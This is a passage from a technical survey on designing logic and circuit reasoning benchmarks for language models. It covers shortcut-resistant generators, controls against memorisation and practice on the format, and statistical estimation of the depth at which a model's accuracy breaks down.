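In ProofWriter, a dataset of questions about facts and rules, questions of depth 5 had an average of 4.74 mandatory steps. In FLD×2, questions labelled depth 5 averaged only 2.08 mandatory steps, and their shortest proofs averaged 3.08 steps. The FLD×2 averages exclude 35% of the problems at that depth, which the audit's inference rules couldn't derive. In ProverQA, the answer could be reached with fewer statements than the worked solution used in 8% of easy problems, 30% of medium ones and 54% of hard ones,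 so the label was least reliable on the problems meant to be hardest.

A problem with no mandatory steps can still be hard. Given A and a chain of five rules from A to F, a solver can apply the rules one at a time, or first merge neighbouring rules, so that "A implies B" and "B implies C" become "A implies C". There are 42 different proofs of F, and no step belongs to all of them, but each proof takes five steps and uses every rule. ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, also had cells with no mandatory step that took more than one step to solve. Most of these could likewise be solved by different routes through the same clues. The number of mandatory steps also depends on which inference rules are available, since adding an inference rule can make a step avoidable but never mandatory.

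Juran and colleagues also wrote a generator that avoids known shortcuts and checks each finished problem. In 400 propositional logic problems averaging 13.3 steps, every step was mandatory. With ordinary generation using the same rules, mandatory steps still made up 87% of the shortest proofs. The low figures for FLD×2 were therefore avoidable, and a tester can measure the gap before using a dataset.

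### Checks and repairs for a circuit generator

The simplest fix is to balance the answers at each difficulty level. Balancing them only across the whole benchmark could leave mostly true answers at low depths and mostly false ones at high depths. Viakhirev and colleagues compare every score with random guessing or the best constant answer, whichever is higher. When a set is unbalanced, they use the share of the more common answer as the baseline.

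Even when the answers are balanced, other features of a problem can help predict them. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) used problems that ask whether a statement follows from some facts and rules. An existing method balanced the unprovable problems by how far a solver would have to search backwards from the statement. Most of these problems were still shallow for a solver working forwards from the facts, so this forward depth was a clue to the answer. Vompa and Tammet balanced forward depth instead, with 50,000 training problems for each combination of depth and answer.

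Other clues to the answer remained. Whether the statement to be proved was provable correlated positively with how often it appeared in the problem (0.431) and with the number of rules (0.277). To weaken these clues, the researchers made near-copies of problems with small changes that reversed the answer, and added other changes to keep the counts similar. In the combined set, the correlations fell to 0.078 and 0.019. Wu and colleagues had taken a simpler precaution in their chains of true and false statements, making the words "true" and "false" equally common for both answers.

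Discarding questions to balance the answers can create a new shortcut. Suppose a tester generates AND chains of depth 5 and keeps equal numbers of questions with true and false answers. In every question with a true answer, all six inputs are true. A solver that copies the first input is right on all of these and on 32 of every 63 others, or about 75% overall. Balancing the answers also doesn't show whether a model is using the circuit at all, since a model that gives the same answer to almost every question, as some did on deep PROLONG questions, still scores about 50%.

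The generator should therefore also reject circuits whose output ignores most of the gates. It can reverse each gate's result in turn, recompute everything that depends on it, and count how many reversals change the final answer. In the six-gate circuit, all six reversals change the answer with the original inputs, but only the reversals of g5 and g6 do when D is changed to true. A circuit of 128 gates needs 128 recomputations, which take almost no time. The count can be too low when two independent routes lead to the same result. For example, if both inputs to an OR gate are true, reversing either one changes nothing, although a solver still has to compute at least one of them.

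The next repair is to mix gate types, but when they are mixed at random, AND and OR gates can hide earlier mistakes. The 32-level benchmark avoided this by using levels that a solver can undo. The tester can add an AND and keep that property by replacing *a* XOR *b* with *a* XOR (*b* AND *c*) in each level and leaving the other three gates unchanged. A solver can still work backwards from the results to find *d*, then *c*, *b* and *a*. Each result is still true for exactly half of the possible input combinations, but it can no longer be described by a short list of inputs. To make merging levels take more computation as well, the tester should carry more than four values forward.

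Asking for several outputs at once makes guessing less useful. With eight balanced and independent output bits, a random guess gets all of them right 1 time in 256. Each bit has to be balanced, though, because with eight separate AND chains of depth 5, answering "false" for all of them would be right 88% of the time. Requiring every bit to be right also lowers a model's score without any change in its ability. A model that gets each bit right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all eight right only 43% of the time. Reporting both per-bit and all-bits accuracy shows how much of a drop comes from the scoring.

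Finally, the tester can write simple programs that use the known shortcuts and run them on every level.

| Baseline solver | Method | Score on a vulnerable circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Gives the commoner answer at that level | 98.4% on AND chains of depth 5 |
| Last gate | Answers "false" for AND and "true" for OR | 75% on mixed AND and OR chains |
| Short reader | Reads five gates back from the output, then guesses | 98.4% on deep AND and OR chains |
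| Input counter | Checks whether an odd number of inputs are true | 100% on XOR chains |
| Last setting | Finds the last gate that set the value and counts reversals | 100% on chains with one running value |
| Surface statistics | Learns to predict the answer from counts of gates, inputs and lines | Depends on what the generator leaks |

These programs need very little compute, so the tester can use 10,000 questions per level and measure each score to within about one percentage point. If a baseline does much better than chance, the tester should change the generator or report that baseline's score as the floor for the level. Unlike the other baselines, the input counter and the last-setting solver compute the right answer. If they succeed, the stated depth is misleading, but a model using the same method may still have reasoned.

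*PetriBench* (2026) includes a test like the one in the last row of the table. Its questions are about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. A predictor that used only simple counts from the question stayed within about five percentage points of the trivial baseline on all six tasks and scored below the baseline on two. This is good evidence against shortcuts based on those counts, but a model could still use a pattern that the counts don't capture.

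### A benchmark with proofs against guessing

The 2026 GF(2) circuit-reconstruction benchmark goes further, with a proof that some partial strategies can't work. GF(2) is arithmetic with only 0 and 1, in which addition is XOR and multiplication is AND. Any Boolean function can be written as an XOR of AND terms. The model has to work out the next piece of a partly hidden circuit rather than evaluate a known one.

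Each term in the circuit is the AND of one "address" bit, which switches the term on or off, and a few "payload" bits. The model receives all the terms found so far and 32 example inputs, each with the circuit's output. The next term is switched on in every example, and the model has to identify that term's payload bits. In the main experiments, each term used three of 12 payload bits, so the model had to find the one correct combination out of 220.

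A smaller example has five payload bits, v1 to v5, and terms that each use two of them. The known term is a1 AND v1 AND v2.

| a1 | Payload bits that are 1 | Output | Known term | New term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | v1, v2, v4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | v2, v3, v4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In each row, the solver computes the known term and XORs it with the output, which leaves the value of the new term. That value is 1 in both rows, so both of the new term's payload bits must be 1 in both rows. Only v2 and v4 meet that condition, so the new term uses them. The same procedure works with hundreds of known terms and doesn't need more examples as the number of known terms grows.

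The known terms are useless on their own, because the generator chooses each term's payload bits independently of the earlier terms. A solver that sees only the known terms has a 1 in 220 chance of answering correctly, however many there are.

The examples are also of little use without the known terms, because those terms hide the new one. Suppose each term that is switched on equals 1 with probability ρ. The XOR of *m* such terms is 0 with probability ½[1 + (1 − 2ρ)^*m*], because each extra term multiplies the difference between the probabilities of 0 and 1 by 1 − 2ρ. The output matches the new term when the XOR of the known terms is 0. If ρ is 0.4, this happens 60% of the time with one known term switched on and 50.016% of the time with five, and the excess over 50% shrinks exponentially as the number of known terms rises.

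This second proof is weaker than the first because it covers each example separately, not what a solver might learn from all 32 together. A further result bounds the chance that any of the 32 examples has too few terms switched on to hide the new one, but the bound is only useful with more than about 55 known terms. The designers therefore tested the benchmark with simulations. They compared four solvers, one with all the information and others that had only the history, only the examples, or only part of the known terms. With 31 or more known terms, only the solver with all the information succeeded. The designers also chose the examples so that counting which bits were often 1 wouldn't reveal the answer.

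The designers then tested four Qwen3 models, an "Instruct" version and a "Thinking" version that reasons at length, at each of two sizes, 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The 3,000 questions were split evenly between 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 known terms. The 4B Instruct model did no better than chance even on the easiest questions. The other three did better with few known terms but got worse as the number rose. The 30B Thinking model was well ahead of its Instruct version on the easier questions, but its accuracy had also collapsed by 31 terms.

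The designers estimated how much of the history the models used by comparing the models' accuracy with that of a solver given only the first *k* known terms. For each term added to the history, the best-matching *k* rose by only 0.71 to 0.85 for the 30B models. With a Python tool, it rose by 0.96 to 1.08 across all four models. The tool improved the Instruct models' accuracy, though it still declined as the history grew, while the Thinking models stayed accurate with far more known terms.

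The two frontier models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both with high reasoning effort. They had no access to tools in the no-tools condition, so the result didn't depend on them following an instruction not to use tools.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
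| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from answering another four questions with tools at 255 terms. Counting these as failures would lower its score from 96% to 88%, which is still far above 1%.

Tools made far too large a difference to be explained by sampling chance, but the sample is too small to determine the level at which the models began to fail. With only ten questions per model and condition at 15 terms, a score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 30% to 85%. Both models lost nearly all of their accuracy between 15 and 127 terms, and there were no questions in that range.

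A further experiment tested whether the tool helped by running code or by prompting the model to think like a programmer. After the two Qwen3 Thinking models had solved a question with 31 known terms, the designers left the successful program and its output in the conversation, turned off the tool and asked for the next term. The models could revise their answer up to three times. The 4B model's accuracy fell from 0.2% to 0%, and the 30B model's stayed at 0.4%, so having a working program did not help the models without a tool to run it.

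The benchmark uses "depth" to mean the number of known terms, not circuit depth. The known terms don't depend on one another, and a solver can XOR their values in any order, as in the XOR chain. With 255 terms, two levels of gates are enough for the ANDs and eight more for the XORs, giving a circuit depth of 10. The computation is still long, because 255 terms across 32 examples give 8,160 values to compute, although a solver can skip those whose address bit is 0. When the models failed without tools, the task they failed at combined this long but shallow computation with inferring the missing term.

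## Controls against memorised answers and practice on the format

A circuit without shortcuts can still be familiar to a model. The exact question and its answer may have been in the training data. The gate names may be so familiar that the model applies their usual rules even when the question gives different ones. The developer may also have trained the model on thousands of questions from the same generator. Writing new questions solves only the first of these problems. Familiar gate names need a separate control, and rewording the questions cannot remove the effect of practice on the task.

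### How many different questions exist

Suppose a circuit has four inputs, and each gate is an AND, OR or XOR gate that reads two different earlier wires. The first gate can read any of 6 pairs of wires and be any of 3 types, which makes 18 circuits. Each circuit has 16 combinations of input values, so there are 288 instances with one gate. Every gate adds a wire, so the second gate can read any of 10 pairs and the third any of 15. With three gates, there are 16 × 3³ × 6 × 10 × 15 = 388,800 instances.

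The table shows how quickly the number of instances grows, and what share of them a training set of 100,000 or a million random instances would cover.

| Gates | Instances | Met in 100,000 questions | Met in a million questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 388,800 | 23% | 92% |
| 5 | About 2 billion | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 10 | About 2 × 10^20 | Practically none | Practically none |
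| 20 | About 10^47 | Practically none | Practically none |

Drawing new questions at random therefore protects against memorised answers at the deep levels but not at the shallow ones. In a set of 200 one-gate questions, about 56 will repeat an earlier question. This does little harm, because all 288 possible one-gate questions depend on just 12 facts that a model needs to know anyway, the four rows of each gate's truth table. Memorisation is a more serious risk with three-gate questions, since a model could have seen most of them without being able to combine gates.

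Different long prompts can contain the same question, so the tester should count only the part of the circuit that can affect the answer. In the 32-level benchmark, every prompt lists 128 gates, and the same full prompt will practically never occur twice. But a question at depth 4 depends only on the first four levels. The program can arrange the four values in 24 orders at each level, so there are at most 24⁴ × 16 × 4, or about 21 million, different questions at depth 4, and up to 7 trillion at depth 8.

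### Keeping the questions new

A tester can publish the generator and still keep the questions private, because nobody can reproduce them without the seed. The following routine works for repeated rounds of testing:

1. Draw a long random seed for each round and keep it private. Anyone with the generator could guess seeds such as 1, 2 and 3.
2. Publish a hash of the seed before testing. A hash is a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. Readers can use it later to confirm that the tester didn't switch seeds after seeing the results.
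3. Convert every question to a standard form by removing the gates that don't affect the answer, then renaming and sorting the rest by a fixed rule. Questions that differ only in their names or line order should then look the same.
4. Compare the standard forms with each other and with those from earlier rounds, and discard repeats.
5. Publish the seed after the round, and don't use those questions again to compare models.
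6. Generate a new set for the next round, and run at least one older model on it to check that the difficulty hasn't changed.

Retiring the questions matters even if the tester never publishes them, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company's servers, and anyone who has a circuit can compute its answer. The fourth step will fail at the shallowest levels, where only 288 different questions exist and two rounds of 200 would need 400. The tester can use all 288 to check that the model understands the notation, and leave them out of the comparison between models.

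### What happens when the wording changes

Researchers began to vary the wording of school maths problems in collections such as GSM8K because each problem has fixed text and numbers. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to separate reasoning from memory or sensitivity to phrasing. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the GSM8K problems into templates for a benchmark called GSM-Symbolic. *LPDS* (2026) explains that each template keeps the steps of the solution but allows names, numbers and other details to change. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each problem, found that 25 models did worse on them, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

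That conclusion has not held up well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounted for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight showed a significant change in accuracy, and four of those changes were no longer significant after correcting for the variants' larger numbers. Only two models seemed to fail purely because they relied on patterns from their training data. With only 100 original problems, the test may have missed real drops, and all 20 models were older ones with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Rewording circuits can introduce a similar confound. If the new version is also harder to read or compute, a lower score is weak evidence that the model had memorised the original.

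In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) were more careful to keep the difficulty the same. They used 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of a language from a few translated examples. They disguised each language by swapping its letters and letter combinations. Experts wrote separate swapping rules for each problem so that it stayed solvable. In Turkish, for example, the vowel in the suffix meaning "without" depends on the vowel before it, so the swaps had to keep together the vowels that behave alike.

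The best models scored about 59% on the original problems and at most 48% on the disguised ones. In a randomised trial with 172 people, disguising the problems lowered performance by 5.7%, so unfamiliar spelling probably explains some of the models' drop. The human figure isn't directly comparable, because the trial used six of the easier problems.

The models also did worse on disguised versions of problems that were still unpublished at the time, so leaked answers can't fully explain the gap. Knowing the language was an advantage in itself. When the researchers removed information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got about 7% of the hard-to-guess answers right in the original spelling, but only about 1% in the disguised version. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh.

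Someone testing a model on circuits can run the same check by deleting the line for one gate that the answer depends on. In the 32-level benchmark, which uses only XOR and NOT gates, the missing value is equally likely to be true or false, and so is the answer. A model that still scores well above 50% must be getting information from somewhere else.

### Unfamiliar names and altered puzzles

Changing the names in a question can make it harder. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated logical formulas and asked models to pick the correct negation of each from four options. They named the variables with capital letters, words describing films, or random 20-character strings. On formulas of depth 12, the seven models averaged 66% accuracy with letters, 61% with film words and 57% with random strings.

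Letters were not always the easiest names, though the researchers conclude that they were, probably because letters are common in training data. At depth 12, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% with letters and 80% with film words. At depth 8, DeepSeek R1 scored 17% with letters and 88% with film words. The models shortened the random strings to single letters in their reasoning and made copying mistakes, so the length of the names may explain some of the drop. Random two-letter names, as in the 32-level benchmark, avoid most of this problem.

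Malek and colleagues found clearer signs of memorisation when they made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing a few characters. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some mathematics. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

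On the full set, o1's accuracy fell from 86.7% on the original puzzles to 59.8% on the trivial ones. In 22 of the 97 cases, it answered wrongly and gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle. To test whether the models could solve the trivial versions at all, the researchers retold 64 of them in different settings, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. The table shows the accuracy of five of the nine models on those 64.

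| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |

All nine models did better on the retold versions, which suggests that the familiar wording had misled them. But seven still scored lower on the retold versions than on the original, harder puzzles. They may have remembered solutions to the originals that they couldn't have worked out. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and o3 was hardly affected, so newer models would have to be tested separately.

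A tester can alter well-known circuits in the same way. A full adder, for example, adds three bits, and one of its outputs is (A XOR B) XOR C. If the tester changes the first XOR to OR, the output differs only when A and B are both true. With A and B true and C false, the standard circuit gives false and the altered one gives true. The tester should use only inputs for which A and B are both true, because a model that recited the standard answer would be right on all the others.

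### Renamed and redefined gates

A model may rely on the usual meaning of a gate's name even when the question defines it differently. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested three models on 30 short questions about logic and circuits, some of which gave a familiar symbol a new meaning. One question defined a NAND gate as giving 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the rule for AND and the reverse of the usual rule for NAND. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the definition and used the standard truth table, while ChatGPT-5.2 Pro followed the new definition.

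On another question, the two models' results were reversed. In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", and a plus sign means "or". The question redefined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B, where A′ means "not A". Under the new definition, this is A + B + A′ + B, which is always true. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the definition, while ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro applied the usual rules and answered B.

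Across the questions with redefined symbols, the models scored 85.7%, 85.7% and 71.4%, which matches 6, 6 and 5 right answers out of 7. Such a small test can show that the mistake happens but not how often. The scoring is also open to dispute. Thota and colleagues count Claude's NAND answer as an error only if the marking scheme requires models to follow the question's definition, and a model that openly rejects a misleading definition hasn't necessarily misunderstood it.

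A generator can produce a much larger test by printing the same circuit in three versions:

- with the usual gate names and rules
- with invented names, such as "a dax gate gives true when at least one input is true"
- with familiar names and swapped rules, such as AND for the OR rule and OR for the AND rule

The difference in performance between the first two versions measures how much having to look up definitions hurts the model. If performance drops further when familiar names have swapped rules, the model's existing knowledge is probably interfering. All three versions should state every rule so that their prompts are about equally long. The Novel Operator Test applies a similar idea to written reasoning.

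The input values matter here too. The table evaluates the six-gate circuit with A, B and C true and D false.

| Gate | Usual rules | AND and OR swapped |
|---|---|---|
| g1 = A AND B | true | true |
| g2 = B OR C | true | true |
| g3 = g1 XOR g2 | false | false |
| g4 = NOT g3 | true | true |
| g5 = g3 AND D | false | false |
| g6 = g4 OR g5 | true | false |

A model that ignores the new rules will answer "true" and be wrong. But the two sets of rules give the same answer for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, including the original inputs, where only A and C are true. The generator should evaluate each question under both sets of rules and keep only those whose answers differ.

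### Training on the generator

None of these changes can compensate for a model having practised the task. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much practice can help by training models on questions from ScaleLogic, the paper's own generator. Each question lists facts and rules, then four possible conclusions, only one of which can be proved. The simplest version has only rules such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal". Four richer versions successively add "and", "not", "or" and rules about "anyone".

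The generator builds a full proof for every conclusion, then breaks three of the proofs by removing or altering one statement in each. A solver therefore has to put about as much work into the wrong conclusions as into the right one. The generator also draws new names for every question and replaces words such as "cat" with random five-letter strings. The model sees each training question only once, so remembering particular questions or words helps little.

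The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes responses like those that led to a correct answer more likely. In the richest version of the task, where random guessing would score 25%, 98 training steps on questions up to depth 8 raised the model's accuracy on new questions from 34% to 90%.

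Deeper questions took more training, and how much more depended on the logic. The number of steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as depth to the power 1.05 in the simplest version and 2.60 in the richest, so doubling the depth took about twice as much training in the simplest and six times as much in the richest. Prompt length didn't explain the difference. A simple task of depth 96, with prompts of about 3,000 tokens, took 80 steps, while a rich one of depth 8, with prompts of 744 tokens, took 98.

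The trained skill extended beyond the training depth, but not indefinitely. In the richest version, the researchers trained models on depths up to 14, and the models with the deepest training fell to chance at about three times their training depth. At depth 28, a trained 4B model scored 40%. The researchers also tested six leading models without this training, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.5. Only Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has about 100 times as many parameters, matched the small model at that depth. The comparison is rough because the leading models answered only 30 questions per depth, and a score of 40% on 30 questions is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 25% to 58%.

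Wang and colleagues also tested whether the small model had only got used to the format. They trained other copies on the same kind of questions, but rewarded them for correct formatting, rewarded them at random, or had them imitate worked proofs. The table compares these copies with the original model and the one rewarded for correct answers, all on the richest version at depth 8. ZebraLogic is the set of grid puzzles mentioned earlier.

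| Training | New ScaleLogic questions | Average of eight maths and science benchmarks | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| Reward for correct format | 37.4% | 49.4% | 62.5% |
| Random reward | 32.2% | 48.1% | 61.5% |
| Imitating worked proofs | 97.3% | 24.1% | 4.1% |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3% | 55.7% | 75.1% |

Familiarity with the format added about three points at most. The model that imitated proofs did best on ScaleLogic but lost about half its accuracy on the maths and science benchmarks. The model rewarded for correct answers improved on everything. It also seems to have learned to construct proofs. When its final answer was right, a theorem prover confirmed that 94.6% of the statements in its reasoning followed from the facts and rules.

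### Practice that keeps up with the model

An adjustable generator is as useful for training as for testing. Faro, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, used generators to give a model questions that it could sometimes solve but not reliably. Their method scores each question by the share of attempts that failed, so a question solved in 2 of 8 attempts scores 0.75. A question that the model always solves scores 0, and so does one it never solves, because the training method can't improve the model using attempts that all have the same result. The program favours generator settings with high scores and makes small changes to them to find new ones, but it also tries some settings at random.

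One task was to calculate the probability of a given result when rolling several dice with different numbers of sides. After 500 training steps with the new method, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 71.8%. The best of the other training methods, which used a fixed pool of settings, reached 33.3%. On the hardest group of questions, the new method reached 20.7%, while the standard alternatives stayed below 5.5%. Without the small changes to settings, the new method's accuracy fell to 33.5%. The gains on other tasks were often smaller. In Countdown, where the model combines numbers to reach a target, accuracy was 50.9% with the new method and 44.7% with the best alternative.

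Faro and colleagues kept the exact settings of their test questions out of training, but the model had practised on dice problems with similar settings. The test therefore measured how far its skill extended within one type of problem. A circuit benchmark has the same weakness if the tester holds back circuits of depth 20 but a developer can train on depths 18, 19 and 21.

### Holding back whole families of circuits

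A stronger control is to hold back whole families of circuits. The public generator might produce layered XOR circuits and trees of AND and OR gates, while the tester keeps arithmetic circuits and majority-gate circuits private. The private families should differ in how their gates connect and in what they compute, since changing only the names would test only wording. The tester can publish a few examples of the notation so that a model doesn't fail just because it misreads the question.

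A model may score lower on a private family because that family is harder, so the tester needs to compare it with other models before treating the gap as evidence of practice on the public ones. Suppose an older model, released before the public generator, reaches depth 12 on the public circuits and depth 10 on the private ones. If a newer model reaches depths 24 and 11, nearly all of its improvement is on circuits that its developer could have used for training. If it reaches 24 and 20, the improvement is more general.

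The tester can check how well this works by training a small open model on the public families and measuring how much its scores on the private ones change. The ScaleLogic results suggest that the result depends on the training method. If ZebraLogic had been the private family, the model trained to imitate proofs would have been easy to spot, because it scored 97.3% on the public task and 4.1% on ZebraLogic. The model rewarded for correct answers improved on both, so it would have looked like a generally better reasoner.

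A large gap between a model's scores on public and private circuit families is good evidence of narrow practice if other models don't share it, but a small gap doesn't rule practice out. Developers can write their own circuit generators, and one of these may happen to cover a private family. A private family also loses some of its value each time the tester sends its questions to a company's servers, so it is best to hold several in reserve.

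### Whether practice counts as contamination

Contamination usually means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. A model that has practised on other circuits from the same generator isn't contaminated by this definition, because it has never seen the test question. If the tester has removed the shortcuts, the model has to do the computation to answer reliably. The source of the skill doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether a model can evaluate circuits of depth 20.

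The objection is that people rarely care about circuits for their own sake. They use the score to compare models or to estimate how well a model can follow long chains of steps in general, and practice makes it less reliable for both. At depth 28, a 4-billion-parameter model matched one about 100 times its size on ScaleLogic, which reflects their training more than their general ability. The model that imitated proofs is a clearer case, since its ScaleLogic score rose to 97.3% while its reasoning on other tasks collapsed.

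It makes sense to treat practice on the format as a condition of the test and report it with the score. Developers could state whether they trained on the public generator or a similar one, and to what depth. For open models, the tester can also give every model the same amount of practice before comparing them. That removes much of the advantage of earlier practice, but the result then also depends on how quickly each model learns.

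## Finding the difficulty at which a model begins to fail

After a model has answered questions at several depths, the tester uses its right and wrong answers to estimate the depth at which it begins to fail, with a margin of error. The usual method is to fit a smooth curve to the results and find the depth where it crosses a chosen accuracy. How well this works depends on which depths the tester picks, how many questions there are at each, and whether the model's accuracy falls gradually, as the curve does.

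### The accuracy curve

A common choice of curve is

P(d) = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(s(d − d0)))

Here P(d) is the probability of a right answer at depth *d*, *g* is the chance level, d0 is the threshold, and *s* sets how steeply accuracy falls. The term 1/(1 + exp(s(d − d0))) falls from nearly 1 on easy circuits to nearly 0 on hard ones. One can read it as the share of questions the model works out, with the rest guessed. At d0 this share is one half, so accuracy is halfway between chance and 100%, which is 75% on a yes/no task with a chance level of 50%.

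Many published thresholds use 50% instead. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fitted accuracy against difficulty on generated problems and put a model's boundary where the fitted accuracy drops to 50%. That threshold suits questions with many possible answers, but it would be useless on yes/no circuits because a model that only guesses scores about 50% at every depth.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions at each of six depths, with these invented results:

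| Depth | Right answers out of 100 | Fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99 | 99.2% |
| 8 | 97 | 96.1% |
| 12 | 83 | 84.8% |
| 16 | 68 | 65.4% |
| 20 | 52 | 54.0% |
| 24 | 49 | 50.8% |

A fitting program gives d0 = 14.0 and *s* = 0.41 as the values that make these results most probable. As a rough check, a straight line from 83% at depth 12 to 68% at depth 16 crosses 75% at depth 14.1. The 95% interval for the threshold is about 12.8 to 15.3. One way to compute this interval is to draw new results at random from the fitted curve, fit those, repeat this a thousand times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the thresholds.

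The interval is wide because 100 questions give only a rough estimate of accuracy. At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or 4.3 percentage points, so the measured score will usually fall between 66% and 84%. Near the threshold, this curve falls by about 5 points per level, so a 4.3-point error in accuracy shifts the estimated threshold by almost a whole level. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. The questions also need to use different circuits, since asking about ten circuits ten times each gives much less information than asking about a hundred circuits once each.

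The curve as written also assumes that the model is always right on very easy circuits. Models sometimes get those wrong too, for example by miscopying a value, and the fitted curve may then be too shallow. Psychologists have the same problem with people who press the wrong key. The curve in *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) therefore has a fourth parameter, the lapse rate, which lowers the ceiling from 100% to, say, 98%. A tester who needs only the threshold can estimate both and ignore the lapse rate.

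### Errors per gate

A threshold can look like a sudden loss of ability when the model is only making rare mistakes that add up. If a model evaluates each gate correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the probability of no error in *n* gates is 0.99^*n*. About half of runs are free of error at 69 gates, and about 90% at 10 gates. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives ln(*r*)/ln(*p*) as the number of steps that a model with accuracy *p* per step can complete with success rate *r*. Raising accuracy per gate from 99% to 99.9%, less than one percentage point, therefore increases the circuit length at which half of runs are free of error tenfold, from about 69 gates to about 693.

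This calculation is about runs without errors, but a run with errors can still end in the right answer. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the necessary assumption that the answer is right if and only if every step is right. This assumption does not hold for a parity chain, the chain of XOR gates from earlier, because each mistake flips the running value and a second mistake flips it back. The answer is therefore right whenever the number of mistakes is even.

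Let *q* be the probability that the running value is right and ε the error rate per gate. After one more gate, the value is right if it was right before and the model made no error, or if it was wrong before and the model made an error. This has probability *q*(1 − ε) + (1 − *q*)ε, which is 1 − 2ε times as far from one half as *q* is. Since *q* starts at 1, the probability of a right answer after *n* gates is ½[1 + (1 − 2ε)^*n*].

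The table compares this with a circuit in which a single error leaves the model no better than guessing. The formula for that circuit is ½[1 + (1 − ε)^*n*]. The error rate ε is 1% per gate throughout.

| Gates | No errors | Right answer, XOR chain | Right answer, guessing after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 34 | 71% | 75% | 86% |
| 69 | 50% | 62% | 75% |
| 200 | 13% | 51% | 57% |

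At the same error rate, a model reaches the 75% threshold at 34 gates on one kind of circuit and 69 on the other. The 32-level benchmark is closer to the second kind, because its levels spread an error among the four values until each is wrong about half the time. The relevant count for that benchmark is the number of gates the answer depends on, which is larger than the depth.

Even in a plain parity chain, some errors don't reverse the value. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) tests models on a story in which people either flip a coin or leave it alone, and lists eight possible mistakes in the written steps. They include misremembering an action, updating the coin wrongly, leaving out a person and miscopying the final state. Leaving out someone who didn't flip the coin doesn't change the answer. Miscopying the final state can happen only once, however long the story is.

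### Error rates that change along the way

With a constant error rate, accuracy starts falling at the first gate and falls fastest there. Many measured curves stay near 100% for a while and then drop, which suggests that errors become more common as the task gets longer.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a running total. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and in each turn named one word whose number the model had to add to the total. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers then edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the totals wrong. The more totals were wrong, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including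 models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Wrong totals didn't have this effect on Qwen3 models with thinking switched on. They mostly ignored their answers from earlier turns, so the result doesn't settle whether a mistake inside one long chain of thought makes further mistakes more likely.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found that the error rate per step rises with depth on puzzles where the model has to find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement into another. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10. If its error rate per step were constant, it would have solved 0.78³, or 47%, at depth 30, but it solved only 34%. An error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step fits both results. The researchers inferred these rates from the accuracy curve, though, and deep puzzles may also be harder because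 there are more possible moves to search through.

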